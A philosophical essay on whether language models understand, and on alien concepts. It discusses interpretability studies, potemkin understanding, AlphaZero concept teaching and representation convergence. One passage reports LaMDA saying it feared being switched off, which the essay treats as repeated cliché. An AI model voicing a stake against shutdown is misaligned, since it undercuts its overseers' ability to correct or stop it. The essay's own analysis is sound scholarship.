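Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum (about 92, according to Beckmann and Queloz), and another works out that the last digit must be 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got this result, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, so the training text presumably explains it many times. The model seems to have learned to add from examples of sums and to explain addition from written explanations, and nothing in its training made its explanations match the way it adds.

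Choi argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that support the answer, not a report of the process that produced it, and that neither people nor models have transparent access to their own mechanisms. Carrying the 1 shows why 95 is right. But the researchers asked how the model had found the answer, and an adult who has just carried a 1 can usually report having done so. The mismatch is therefore some evidence that models know less than people about how they do sums, but only weak evidence that they don't understand addition, because a person can be very good at catching a ball and wrong about how she does it.

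Similar caution applies to a model's general statements about itself. In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked in February 2026 whether it understands the text it generates, answered no and said it predicts patterns. As Defays points out, developers train such systems to avoid claiming consciousness or agency, so the answer is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT understands.

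### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A mismatch between explaining a task and doing it matters more when the model does the task wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start by asking why exams work for people. A few questions can reveal whether someone understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. Anyone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question reveals the mistake.

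Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones. Let f\* be the correct interpretation, and Fₕ the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any f in Fₕ:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all the questions in S correctly. The same questions are a valid test of models if models can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people can. A model that can misunderstand it in other ways may pass the test and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

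In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model went wrong in using a concept that it had defined correctly:

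| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates for the first task, classification, are twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inflates the numbers, and halves the rates for all three tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues say that they scaled only the classification rates, so the rates for the other two tasks should not be halved.

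The post's other criticism is better: people can have potemkin understanding too, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. Their study therefore shows that models' definitions are a poor guide to their other answers, but not how much poorer a guide they are than people's. The rhyme example is still striking, because hardly anyone who can explain ABAB would struggle to find a rhyming word.

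Models could fail in this way because they have a consistent but slightly wrong version of a concept, or because they have no consistent version at all. To find out, the researchers asked models to produce examples of a concept and later asked the same models whether these were examples of it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, did so under 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in a broader test, in which models wrote new questions about a subject, answered them and then graded the answers. In one case, a Claude model imagined two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly called them third cousins, but then failed to agree with its own answer. Keyon Vafa's earlier work found an incoherent street map behind directions that were right 99% of the time. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*,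 he argues that AI memorises countless rules and applies them as best it can.

### What newer models do

All the models in the potemkin study are now out of date. Newer tests don't repeat the study exactly, but several look for similar gaps between having knowledge and using it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used short stories about what people know. In such a story, for example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. One question might ask whether she knows that the milk is sour, and another whether she will buy it or complain. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%, and the model systematically chose the wrong one. When the researchers reminded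 it of the character's mental state, its behaviour score rose to 63.2%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for this kind of gap. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the belief without connecting it to its choice of action. The effect of the reminder suggests that much of the gap comes from not using an ability the model has, though a third of the answers were still wrong. Saxena and colleagues tested only small open models, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

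*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave stronger models observations from an imaginary world in which force equals mass times velocity, F = mv, rather than mass times acceleration. In that world, a cart stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. The models had to work out the rules, formulate them and organise them into a theory. They passed only 6 of 15 trials. In four of its five trials, Gemini interpreted the observations using the familiar law, F = ma. Beginners in physics often make the opposite mistake and assume that a moving object needs a constant push.

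*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether frontier models could apply rules for benefits and insurance. Every model tested was right every time on 43 cases with more than one route to qualifying. They did worse when a rule had an exception that itself had exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected an eligible 59-year-old veteran on every run, while GPT-5.4 got the case right every time. Later models did well but not perfectly on a harder set, where Claude Opus 4.7 failed 2 of 20 cases.

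So the strong models of 2026 could still apply knowledge unevenly, but they did so on tasks much harder than finding a rhyme. People would find some of these tasks hard too.

### What AI mathematics adds

In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems have produced results that no person had found. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model guides an evolutionary search for better solutions. On 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In 2026, AI systems went further and proved long-standing conjectures.

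This counts against Mitchell and Krakauer's prediction about which problems favour people and which favour machines. The system could not have looked up a new result in the record of human knowledge, so on their view mathematical research looks like a problem that should favour people. The failures with F = mv fit their prediction better, since the models had only a few observations from which to find a single simple law.

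A new result is less direct evidence of understanding than it may seem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes the novelty in such systems to a search guided by an evaluator, not to the model alone. A model that proposes thousands of candidates can find one that works without understanding why it works. A complete proof is harder to find by trial and error, but its correctness doesn't depend on whether its author understood it. Mathematicians who understand a proof can usually say which step contains the main idea, why the theorem would fail without one of its assumptions, and where else the idea might work. A system that could do this for its own proofs would show understanding of the subject by the ability-based standard, even if it had found them by a method no person could follow.

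People can also gain understanding from a system's result without settling whether the system itself understood anything. In a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that a professional would almost never have considered. The move was highly effective, and professionals later adopted it in their own play.

### What would make it a kind

Many bats hunt in the dark by listening for echoes. Echolocation is a different kind of perception from sight, not a poor version of it. A distinct mechanism explains why it works in total darkness but misses colour, a pattern that bad eyesight could never produce. Most of what zoologists learn about echolocation in some bats also helps them predict what other bats will do.

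A machine-specific kind of understanding would have to meet similar conditions:

- Models succeed and fail in a pattern that a mere shortage of human understanding would not produce.
- A mechanism that people don't share explains the pattern.
- Generalisations drawn from some models hold for others, including models that nobody has tested yet.

It would also have to be understanding, which requires more than success on a list of tasks.

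There is a good deal of evidence that language models have an unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk by a cognitive scientist, suggests that current models succeed and fail in ways unlike any naturally intelligent system. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an extreme example. On visual tasks such as counting the connected parts of a picture, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six frontier models, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on tests of reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. A person who reasoned as well as these models would find the tasks easy.

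*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compares how people and models learn games without being told the rules. In 144 attempts, people accepted 15 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 11 of them. In 119 successful attempts, models accepted 593 wrong conclusions and corrected 451. Both corrected about three-quarters of their wrong conclusions, but models accepted about five per attempt, while people accepted about one every ten attempts. This might mean that models learn by accepting and discarding many more hypotheses, or that people, who were thinking aloud, didn't mention all their wrong ideas.

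The mixture that Beckmann and Queloz describe is the best evidence for the condition about mechanisms. But a different mechanism doesn't always mean a different kind of understanding. Some people trained on the abacus add by moving imaginary beads, and other people carry the 1 on paper, but we wouldn't say they have two kinds of understanding of addition. A mechanism supports a difference in kind only if it explains a difference in what the system can do, and researchers have rarely connected the two. They came close in the case of the syllogisms, where they found both the error and the competing mechanisms that produce it.

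The evidence that generalisations hold across models is weaker. In the F = mv test, each model had trouble at a different stage. Claude sometimes formulated the rules badly, GPT-5.5 found the right rules but often left them in a redundant, unstructured list, and Gemini mostly failed to find them. In the visual tests, the six models solved largely different items, and no item was solved by all of them. This is weaker evidence of differences between the models than it seems, because a model that solves only three of 85 items can't share many with the others.

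Some generalisations do seem to hold. In the first round of tests in *Confidently Wrong*, the models' only errors were rejecting people or claims that qualified. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds that current models and people ground abstract concepts differently when they list the concepts' properties, although it used language models to classify the answers, which may have biased the comparison. Yet *Confidently Wrong* also found that a model's accuracy on the same test can change with an update or a new prompt format, whereas an animal's perception doesn't depend on how someone phrases a question.

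Defays raises a further doubt by distinguishing four forms of understanding: linking words to things, drawing inferences, grasping intentions, and knowing something from experience. Models seem to acquire at least some of the first three just by mastering language, so these may be degrees of structural complexity and not separate kinds. The only major division would then be between understanding that comes from language and understanding that comes from having a living body. On this view, models have only one of these two sources of human understanding, so "less of the same" describes them fairly well. It describes their mathematics badly, because they have gone beyond what people had managed in that field.

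The evidence so far supports only the claim that models have uneven abilities, which don't follow the human pattern and partly differ from one model to the next. This is more modest than the claim that models share a single new kind of understanding, and Mitchell and Krakauer's plural, "modes of understanding", fits it better than the singular.

### Whether the new label changes the subject

People have talked about computer "memory" for decades without inferring that computers reminisce. A critic can say that "machine understanding" is the same sort of phrase, harmless but irrelevant to whether machines understand.

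Schlangen (2023) supports this criticism in *On General Language Understanding*, suggesting that large language models may be able to model language understanding without understanding language. In benchmarks, a correct response counts as a symptom of some inner state, but in ordinary life people treat a sign of understanding as a commitment. If a bank's computer rejects a loan, the applicant wants to know why, and who will take responsibility if the reasons turn out to be bad. Getting models to respond correctly more often may never produce that kind of commitment.

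As an argument against understanding, this assumes that a system must be answerable for what it says in order to understand it. The court interpreter and the solitary reader of a detective novel cast doubt on that assumption. Schlangen also gives a practical reason to care about human-likeness, which is that only human-like understanding guarantees that a system will generalise in the directions people expect. The potemkin study and the F = mv test both show why such a guarantee matters. But human-likeness is not the only possible guarantee. Guide dog trainers know what to expect of dogs because they have studied many of them, without supposing that dogs think like people. A well-established machine-specific kind of understanding could make models predictable in the same way, but researchers don't yet have enough generalisations about models to replace the ones about people.

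In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that we don't need to attribute understanding to models. People use language in patterns, many of them clichés, and text preserves part of this use. A model can recombine these patterns into something that makes sense to readers. For example, when Google's LaMDA said it deeply feared being switched off, it was repeating an idea familiar from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that human hands have shaped. A model's output makes the empty glove look as if it had a living hand inside.

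This account explains very well why the model says it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, since people commonly describe addition that way, but it doesn't explain how the model actually added them. The patterns in human text made it possible to learn addition, but the model developed its own method in training, which combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. A complete account of the model has to include such methods, which raises the question of whether any of them deserve to be called understanding.

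People value understanding because someone who has it can apply a rule to new cases, notice when something has gone wrong and adapt to a change. These abilities provide a reasonable test of whether applying the word "understanding" to a model changes the subject. If the model's internal organisation supported them reliably, we could still draw most of the inferences that make the word useful, which we can't do with a laptop's "memory". If the model could only state the rule, the critic would be right that the subject had changed.

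### Whether models simply understand as people do

Cappelen and Dever argue from ChatGPT's ordinary successes that it has a full set of mental states, so they don't need a special kind of understanding for machines. On their view, a model that answers a question about Madrid understands it in the ordinary sense. Its errors don't refute this, since people also make strange errors, and its mechanism needn't matter any more than the imaginary beads do.

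Cappelen and Dever are right that neither a strange error nor a strange mechanism is enough to deny understanding. Their account of what a success shows is weaker. In people, a correct definition is good evidence of many other abilities, because those abilities usually come together. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often had some of these abilities without the others. Cappelen and Dever could accept this and say that models understand many things with gaps. But if the gaps aren't where a person's would be, someone who hears that the model "understands" leases will expect the wrong things. Cappelen and Dever can keep the word only if they add the information that a separate label was meant to convey.

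### Whether usefulness is enough

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, treat the attribution as a practical matter. Like Dennett, they think that people attribute mental states to one another because this makes behaviour easier to predict, and they argue that people may attribute understanding to models for the same reason. Whether they should depends on how useful it is, and not on whether understanding is an actual property of the model. Scientists may still decline to do so, since they also want their theories to be simple, wide in scope and consistent with what is known about brains.

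This view is close to interpretationism, but it allows more kinds of usefulness to count. Van Dijk and colleagues mention that attributing mental states to a virtual friend can give people a sense of relationship or consolation. An attribution can be useful in this way and still lead to false predictions. If Sita finds it comforting to think that a chatbot understands her grief, her comfort gives her no reason to expect good advice from it.

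If usefulness means successful prediction, van Dijk and colleagues' view still leaves open whether machines have a different kind of understanding. Someone who treats GPT-4o as a person who understands rhyme would expect it to produce a rhyme, but it failed to. A description that predicted both its correct explanation and its failed line would be more useful. Van Dijk and colleagues also say that mental states are inaccessible from outside, in people or machines. But researchers can now inspect and change a model's internal states, so they have more evidence than its behaviour. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to such research, which could show when attributing everyday mental states to a model is likely to mislead.

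### What each verdict lets a user expect

Suppose a tenant gives a model her lease and asks whether she may keep a dog. The model explains the clause on pets, including an exception for assistance animals and a limit on that exception. What she can infer from the correct explanation depends on which view is right.

| View | What she can expect when the model applies the clause | Where she should expect mistakes |
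|---|---|---|
| It understands as people do | It will usually apply the clause correctly, as a person who explained it so well would. | Where a competent person might slip |
| It has less of the same understanding | It will handle easy cases better than hard ones. | Where a trainee would have trouble |
| It has a kind of understanding of its own | It will do what tests on similar models suggest, whether or not a person would. | Where other models have failed, such as long chains of exceptions |
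| It reproduces patterns of human use | It will do best on common questions about common leases. | In unusual leases, where a wrong answer will still sound plausible |
| Attributing understanding is useful or it isn't | She can rely on the attribution as long as its predictions come true. | Wherever the attribution has failed before |

On present evidence, she shouldn't treat the model's explanation of the clause as proof that it will apply the clause correctly. It would be safer to ask about her own case and a few variations, and to compare the answers with the lease. She can check whether any reasons given for a conclusion are good, but she shouldn't assume that they describe how the model reached it. Tests she ran before an update may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves after it.

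Differences between people and models can be an advantage when used well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone beat the doctors with conventional resources by 16 points. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI system each made an independent assessment, and the system then synthesized the two. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

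## Concepts with no human counterpart

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. No school teaches this method, but people are familiar with the sum it produces. A model would differ from people more radically if it sorted things by a property for which people had no concept.

People can lack a concept but still be able to acquire it. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blue, and *siniy*, for darker blue, while English speakers call both blue. An English speaker can learn the distinction from a few paint samples. Someone who has never played chess lacks the concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, but can learn it in a minute. Evidence that a model has concepts people lack today is therefore not evidence that it has concepts no human could ever acquire, which would be far stranger.

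### Alien contents and alien metasemantics

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe two ways an AI system might differ from people. Its states or outputs could have alien contents, which people cannot express. It could also have an alien metasemantics, meaning that its states get their contents from facts unlike those that give human words their meanings.

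In their example of alien content, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and finds a common factor. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of that factor. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. But it might fit no existing category, in which case people wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

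As an example of alien metasemantics, they suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text. The sentence could still mean that snow is white, so the two kinds of alienness can occur separately.

| | Contents people can express | Contents people can't express |
|---|---|---|
| **Content comes from familiar facts** | "Madrid" refers to Madrid through a chain of earlier uses. | A state is about the unknown cause of the early deaths because that cause affected the data. |
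| **Content comes from alien facts** | "Snow is white" has its usual meaning, but because of how an archive stored some text. | An economic adviser's outputs mean probability distributions over strategies, because of games it simulates and the way stock markets react to it. |

Cappelen and Dever's example of the economic adviser is a little awkward because an English reader can learn from the description what the outputs mean. They could answer that describing a content is different from expressing it, just as a description of a painting can leave out much of what the painting shows.

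Not every fact about an object can give it content. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone claiming that a pet rock means it is snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. To exclude such cases, they ask what contents are for. A society without banks or currency could still have a recession if its barter slowed down, but it couldn't have one because everyone needed a haircut, since haircuts have nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, facts about an AI system can determine its contents only if the resulting contents would serve the usual purposes of contents, such as explaining what the system does and letting people judge whether it is rational. Cappelen and Dever call this inquiry meta-metasemantics, and they accept that one can ask the same kind of question about its answers, and so on forever.

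Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that there is an endless series of facts, each determining the one before, and suggests looking for one general theory that covers every possible language, with theories of particular languages as special cases. This approach is simpler and can still exclude the rock. Eklund also points out that philosophers didn't need AI to see that theories designed for humans may be too narrow. If Swampman, the replica created by lightning, has thoughts, then a theory that requires an evolutionary history is already wrong.

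Eklund distinguishes three things that "alien content" could mean:

- **Strange predicates.** The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. A machine might have simple words for categories at least as odd as this.
- **Strange parts of sentences.** A language might have no names or predicates, and build its sentences from expressions of some unfamiliar logical category.
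- **No truth conditions.** A language might describe things without using sentences that can be true or false.

The factor behind the early deaths is a case like "grue", and Eklund doesn't count such cases as properly alien because the language still has a familiar structure. A language can also look very foreign when the difference is only superficial. Speakers who use sentences like "Socrates Plato", for example, might simply have a convention that two names in a row mean that the first person is the second. Conversely, a machine could produce ordinary-looking English whose underlying structure was alien, though Eklund thinks it very unclear whether this is plausible for existing systems. Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because the arguments against them fail, but that leaves open whether any machine uses one.

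In their later book, Cappelen and Dever mention possible evidence of alien content in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activated hundreds of thousands of GPT-2 XL's neurons. One neuron fitted the description "certainty and confidence" quite well, though it also responded to "police". Another seemed to be associated with truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of a neuron's behaviour. Cappelen and Dever are careful not to claim that these findings show alien content. The evidence is weak because superposition can make a single neuron respond to several unrelated things that are each familiar.

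### Finding a state without knowing what it represents

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose a way to look for alien concepts inside language models. They call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model represents and uses it but no adequate human concept exists for it. Their most useful point is that identifying a state is separate from interpreting it. Researchers can find where a state occurs, what activates it and what happens when they change it, and still not know what it represents.

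One hypothetical feature responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A human observer might label the feature "violated expectation", but the model may be responding to a more exact relation that the label only roughly describes.

A candidate has to meet three conditions:

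1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly, across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it has specific effects on the model's computation or behaviour, which random changes of the same size don't have.
3. Attempts to say what it represents give weak or unstable results, although the structure itself is stable.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the usual interpretability methods would miss concepts with no human counterpart. Researchers train probes to detect concepts they already have, and they often judge sparse autoencoders by whether people can make sense of the features. The lack of such concepts in the literature is therefore poor evidence that models have none.

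Nor is this evidence that language models have concepts with no human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues describe their examples as hypothetical, and the third condition is easy to meet for uninteresting reasons. A state may resist interpretation only because researchers haven't yet found the right idea, as was the case with the networks that learned modular multiplication.

Natural language autoencoders, which Pierucci and colleagues also discuss, make the question more measurable. One part of the system describes a model's activations in ordinary language, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction shows how much information the description preserved. A poor reconstruction doesn't show that the missing part can't be put into words, since it might be noise or something a better description would have included. If descriptions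 kept improving but never captured a part of the activations that strongly affected the model's behaviour, that would be much better evidence that the part can't be described.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that most possible distinctions among a model's states are beyond human description. It treats a network as having infinitely many possible internal states:

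1. Every property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a set of states.
2. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings can go in a single numbered list.
3. No numbered list can include every set of states.
4. So some properties have no finite description.

The third step is a theorem of Georg Cantor's. Given any numbered list of properties, we can assign a different state to each and define a new property. The first state has the new property if and only if it lacks the first property on the list, the second state has it if and only if it lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one case, so it isn't on the list.

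The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that any trained model uses an indescribable property. Nearly all the sets it counts are arbitrary collections of states, and these collections make no difference to what a model does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that only experiments can show which distinctions a model uses. They also accept that real networks store numbers with limited precision and so have a finite number of states. For example, three units that can each be on or off have 8 possible states and 2⁸ = 256 possible properties, each of which can be described by listing the states that have it. In a large network such a list would be far too long to write out, but it would be finite.

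The argument is even less relevant than these concessions suggest. It applies equally to a cup of tea, if its temperature is treated as a continuous quantity, and nobody thinks that tea has concepts. More importantly, if researchers can identify a state, the procedure they use to identify it is already a finite description of it. One of Pierucci and colleagues' own examples of a describable property is activity above a certain threshold along a model's "refusal" direction. A xeno-representation that met their first condition would be describable in the same way. It would lack only an explanation of what it represents, and counting strings of symbols can't show whether such an explanation exists.

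### Would we have any reason to call it a concept?

A critic could object that an untranslatable concept isn't just hard to find but makes no sense. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued something like this against philosophers who thought that different cultures or scientific eras could have incomparable systems of concepts. He noticed that they tended to explain the supposedly incomparable system in plain English. His argument against total difference runs roughly as follows:

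1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and speakers of two languages share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other.
2. A completely different scheme would therefore be a language that was largely true but that we couldn't translate.
3. We have no grasp of what it is for a language to be true apart from translating it into our own.
4. So we can't make sense of a completely different scheme.

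The third step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. An adequate theory of truth for German has to imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German sentence. One might answer that success can be evidence of truth even without a translation. If a machine predicts early deaths better than any doctor, its states presumably track something real. Davidson could reply that this evidence also begins a translation, because we now know that the states concern early deaths.

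Davidson accepts that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate of another language matches, and says that "a background of generally successful translation" makes such local failures intelligible. Many of the features that researchers have found in language models represent familiar things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in computer code. A few xeno-representations among these would be local failures of the kind Davidson allows. But if every state of a model were a xeno-representation, there would be little reason to think the model represented anything.

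Cappelen and Dever give two replies to Davidson. First, we might recognise a creature's activity as intelligent sorting but find that none of our categories match how it sorts. This is convincing only for local differences, since we would have to identify the objects it was sorting. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation requires beliefs and desires, which AI systems may not have. This reply is weaker, because a system without beliefs or desires gives us less reason to attribute contents to it. Cappelen and Dever repeat the second reply in *Going Whole Hog*, where it is hard to reconcile with their main thesis that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states.

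Researchers can change a state inside a model and observe the effects, which gives them evidence Davidson didn't consider. But a version of his worry still applies when they ask whether the state represents something or merely has effects. A representation must be able to be wrong, and recognising an error requires some idea of what would have been correct. Experiments can show that an uninterpreted state affects the model's output, but not that the model has made a mistake about whatever the state represents. This problem is easier to solve in a field with its own standard of success, such as a game that can be won or lost.

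### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess concepts that people did not have and teach them to four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions. They looked for these concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and plays better than any person.

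Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that it preferred with lines that it considered worse, and recorded the network's activations at each position. They then searched for a vector v, representing a concept, such that:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation vector at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the one at the same step of a worse line. The inequality means that the concept is at least as strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose as in the one it rejected. The inequality is reversed for lines that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The method favours concept vectors with few non-zero components, to keep out irrelevant information.

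The researchers used two filters to remove most of the uninteresting results. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another AI agent on positions that illustrated it and checking whether the agent got better at similar positions. They tested whether the concept was new by checking whether it contained information present in activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human games. They focused on two late layers of the network, where a comparison of 17,184 positions suggested that AlphaZero's games involved a wider range of concepts than grandmasters' games.

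In one position that the method found, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say the concept roughly involves manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

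The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles. After studying the solutions, they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The study is good evidence that people can learn a concept from examples even if nobody can define it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts, because there were only four participants and they may also have become used to AlphaZero's general style.

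The study also doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn, which probably excluded any that couldn't be taught, and they chose exceptionally strong players as pupils. The concepts may not have been very alien either, since they often combined ideas that chess players already had, though in ways that broke with traditional principles.

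Other research on chess networks gives mixed evidence about how alien they are. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal states, although the network was not trained on human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. They may be right, but a layer close to the output might also discard a familiar concept after using it to choose a move.

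Pierucci and colleagues define xeno-representations as those missing from the "human conceptual repertoire". The AlphaZero study shows that this definition is ambiguous, because the repertoire can grow. If AlphaZero's concepts were outside it before the lessons, some were inside it afterwards. To support the stronger claim that people cannot learn a concept, researchers would have to show that capable people kept failing to learn it from good examples.

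### Do different models arrive at the same concepts?

A concept found in only one model might be an accident of how that model was trained, but if many separately trained models had it, they would more plausibly be responding to something in the world, or at least in their data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks get larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported convergence even between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

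Researchers compare two networks by giving them matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions. Global measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the items. Local measures use only each item's nearest neighbours. For example, if a picture of a saucepan is closest to pictures of a frying pan and a kettle, a local measure checks whether the caption "a saucepan" is closest to the captions for those pictures.

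Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons even when they have nothing in common. The first of two reasons is that wider networks have activation vectors with more components, which raises scores on global measures by chance unless researchers also use more items. Local measures are much less affected, because the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%.

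The second reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that the picture of the saucepan might be paired with a caption about a horse. Any similarity that remains after shuffling must be due to chance. They repeated this many times and counted only the amount by which a real score exceeded what shuffling normally produced. When a study reported the best match among many layers, they applied the same selection to the shuffled data.

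After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Networks still showed significant agreement on which items are neighbours, even between images and text, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the more modest Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. Two networks might both place saucepans near frying pans and trumpets near trombones, but differ in where they place kitchenware as a whole relative to musical instruments.

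Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the disagreement by arranging the possible standards of agreement in a lattice, which orders them by strength. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is one of the weaker standards. This makes the original claim look overstated, though the remaining agreement isn't trivial, since the image and text networks weren't trained to group things in the same way.

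### Why agreement among models is not enough

Even if models are converging on reality, and human concepts also fit reality, models could still have alien concepts, because reality contains far more distinctions than people notice. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't. If a thousand bees respond to the same markings, that is excellent evidence that the markings exist, but it doesn't make them visible to people.

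Pierucci and colleagues likewise point out that two models trained separately could develop the same internal distinction, and that people might be unable to interpret it in either one. The models may also agree because of what they share, such as similar training data and objectives. The shared distinction might then reflect a regularity in text that writers never noticed, and the models' agreement would not help anyone say what that regularity was.

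Even if models and people agreed about which things are similar, they might not have the same concepts. A Russian speaker and an English speaker could arrange a set of blue paint samples in the same order, from lightest to darkest, but the Russian speaker would divide them into two colours. The order alone doesn't reveal where that boundary is, so the English speaker would have to ask, or see enough samples from each side.

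Conversely, people may be able to interpret a concept that only one model has. The grandmasters learned from a single network. They needed good examples and a way to tell whether a plan worked, and it didn't matter whether another network would have made the same moves.
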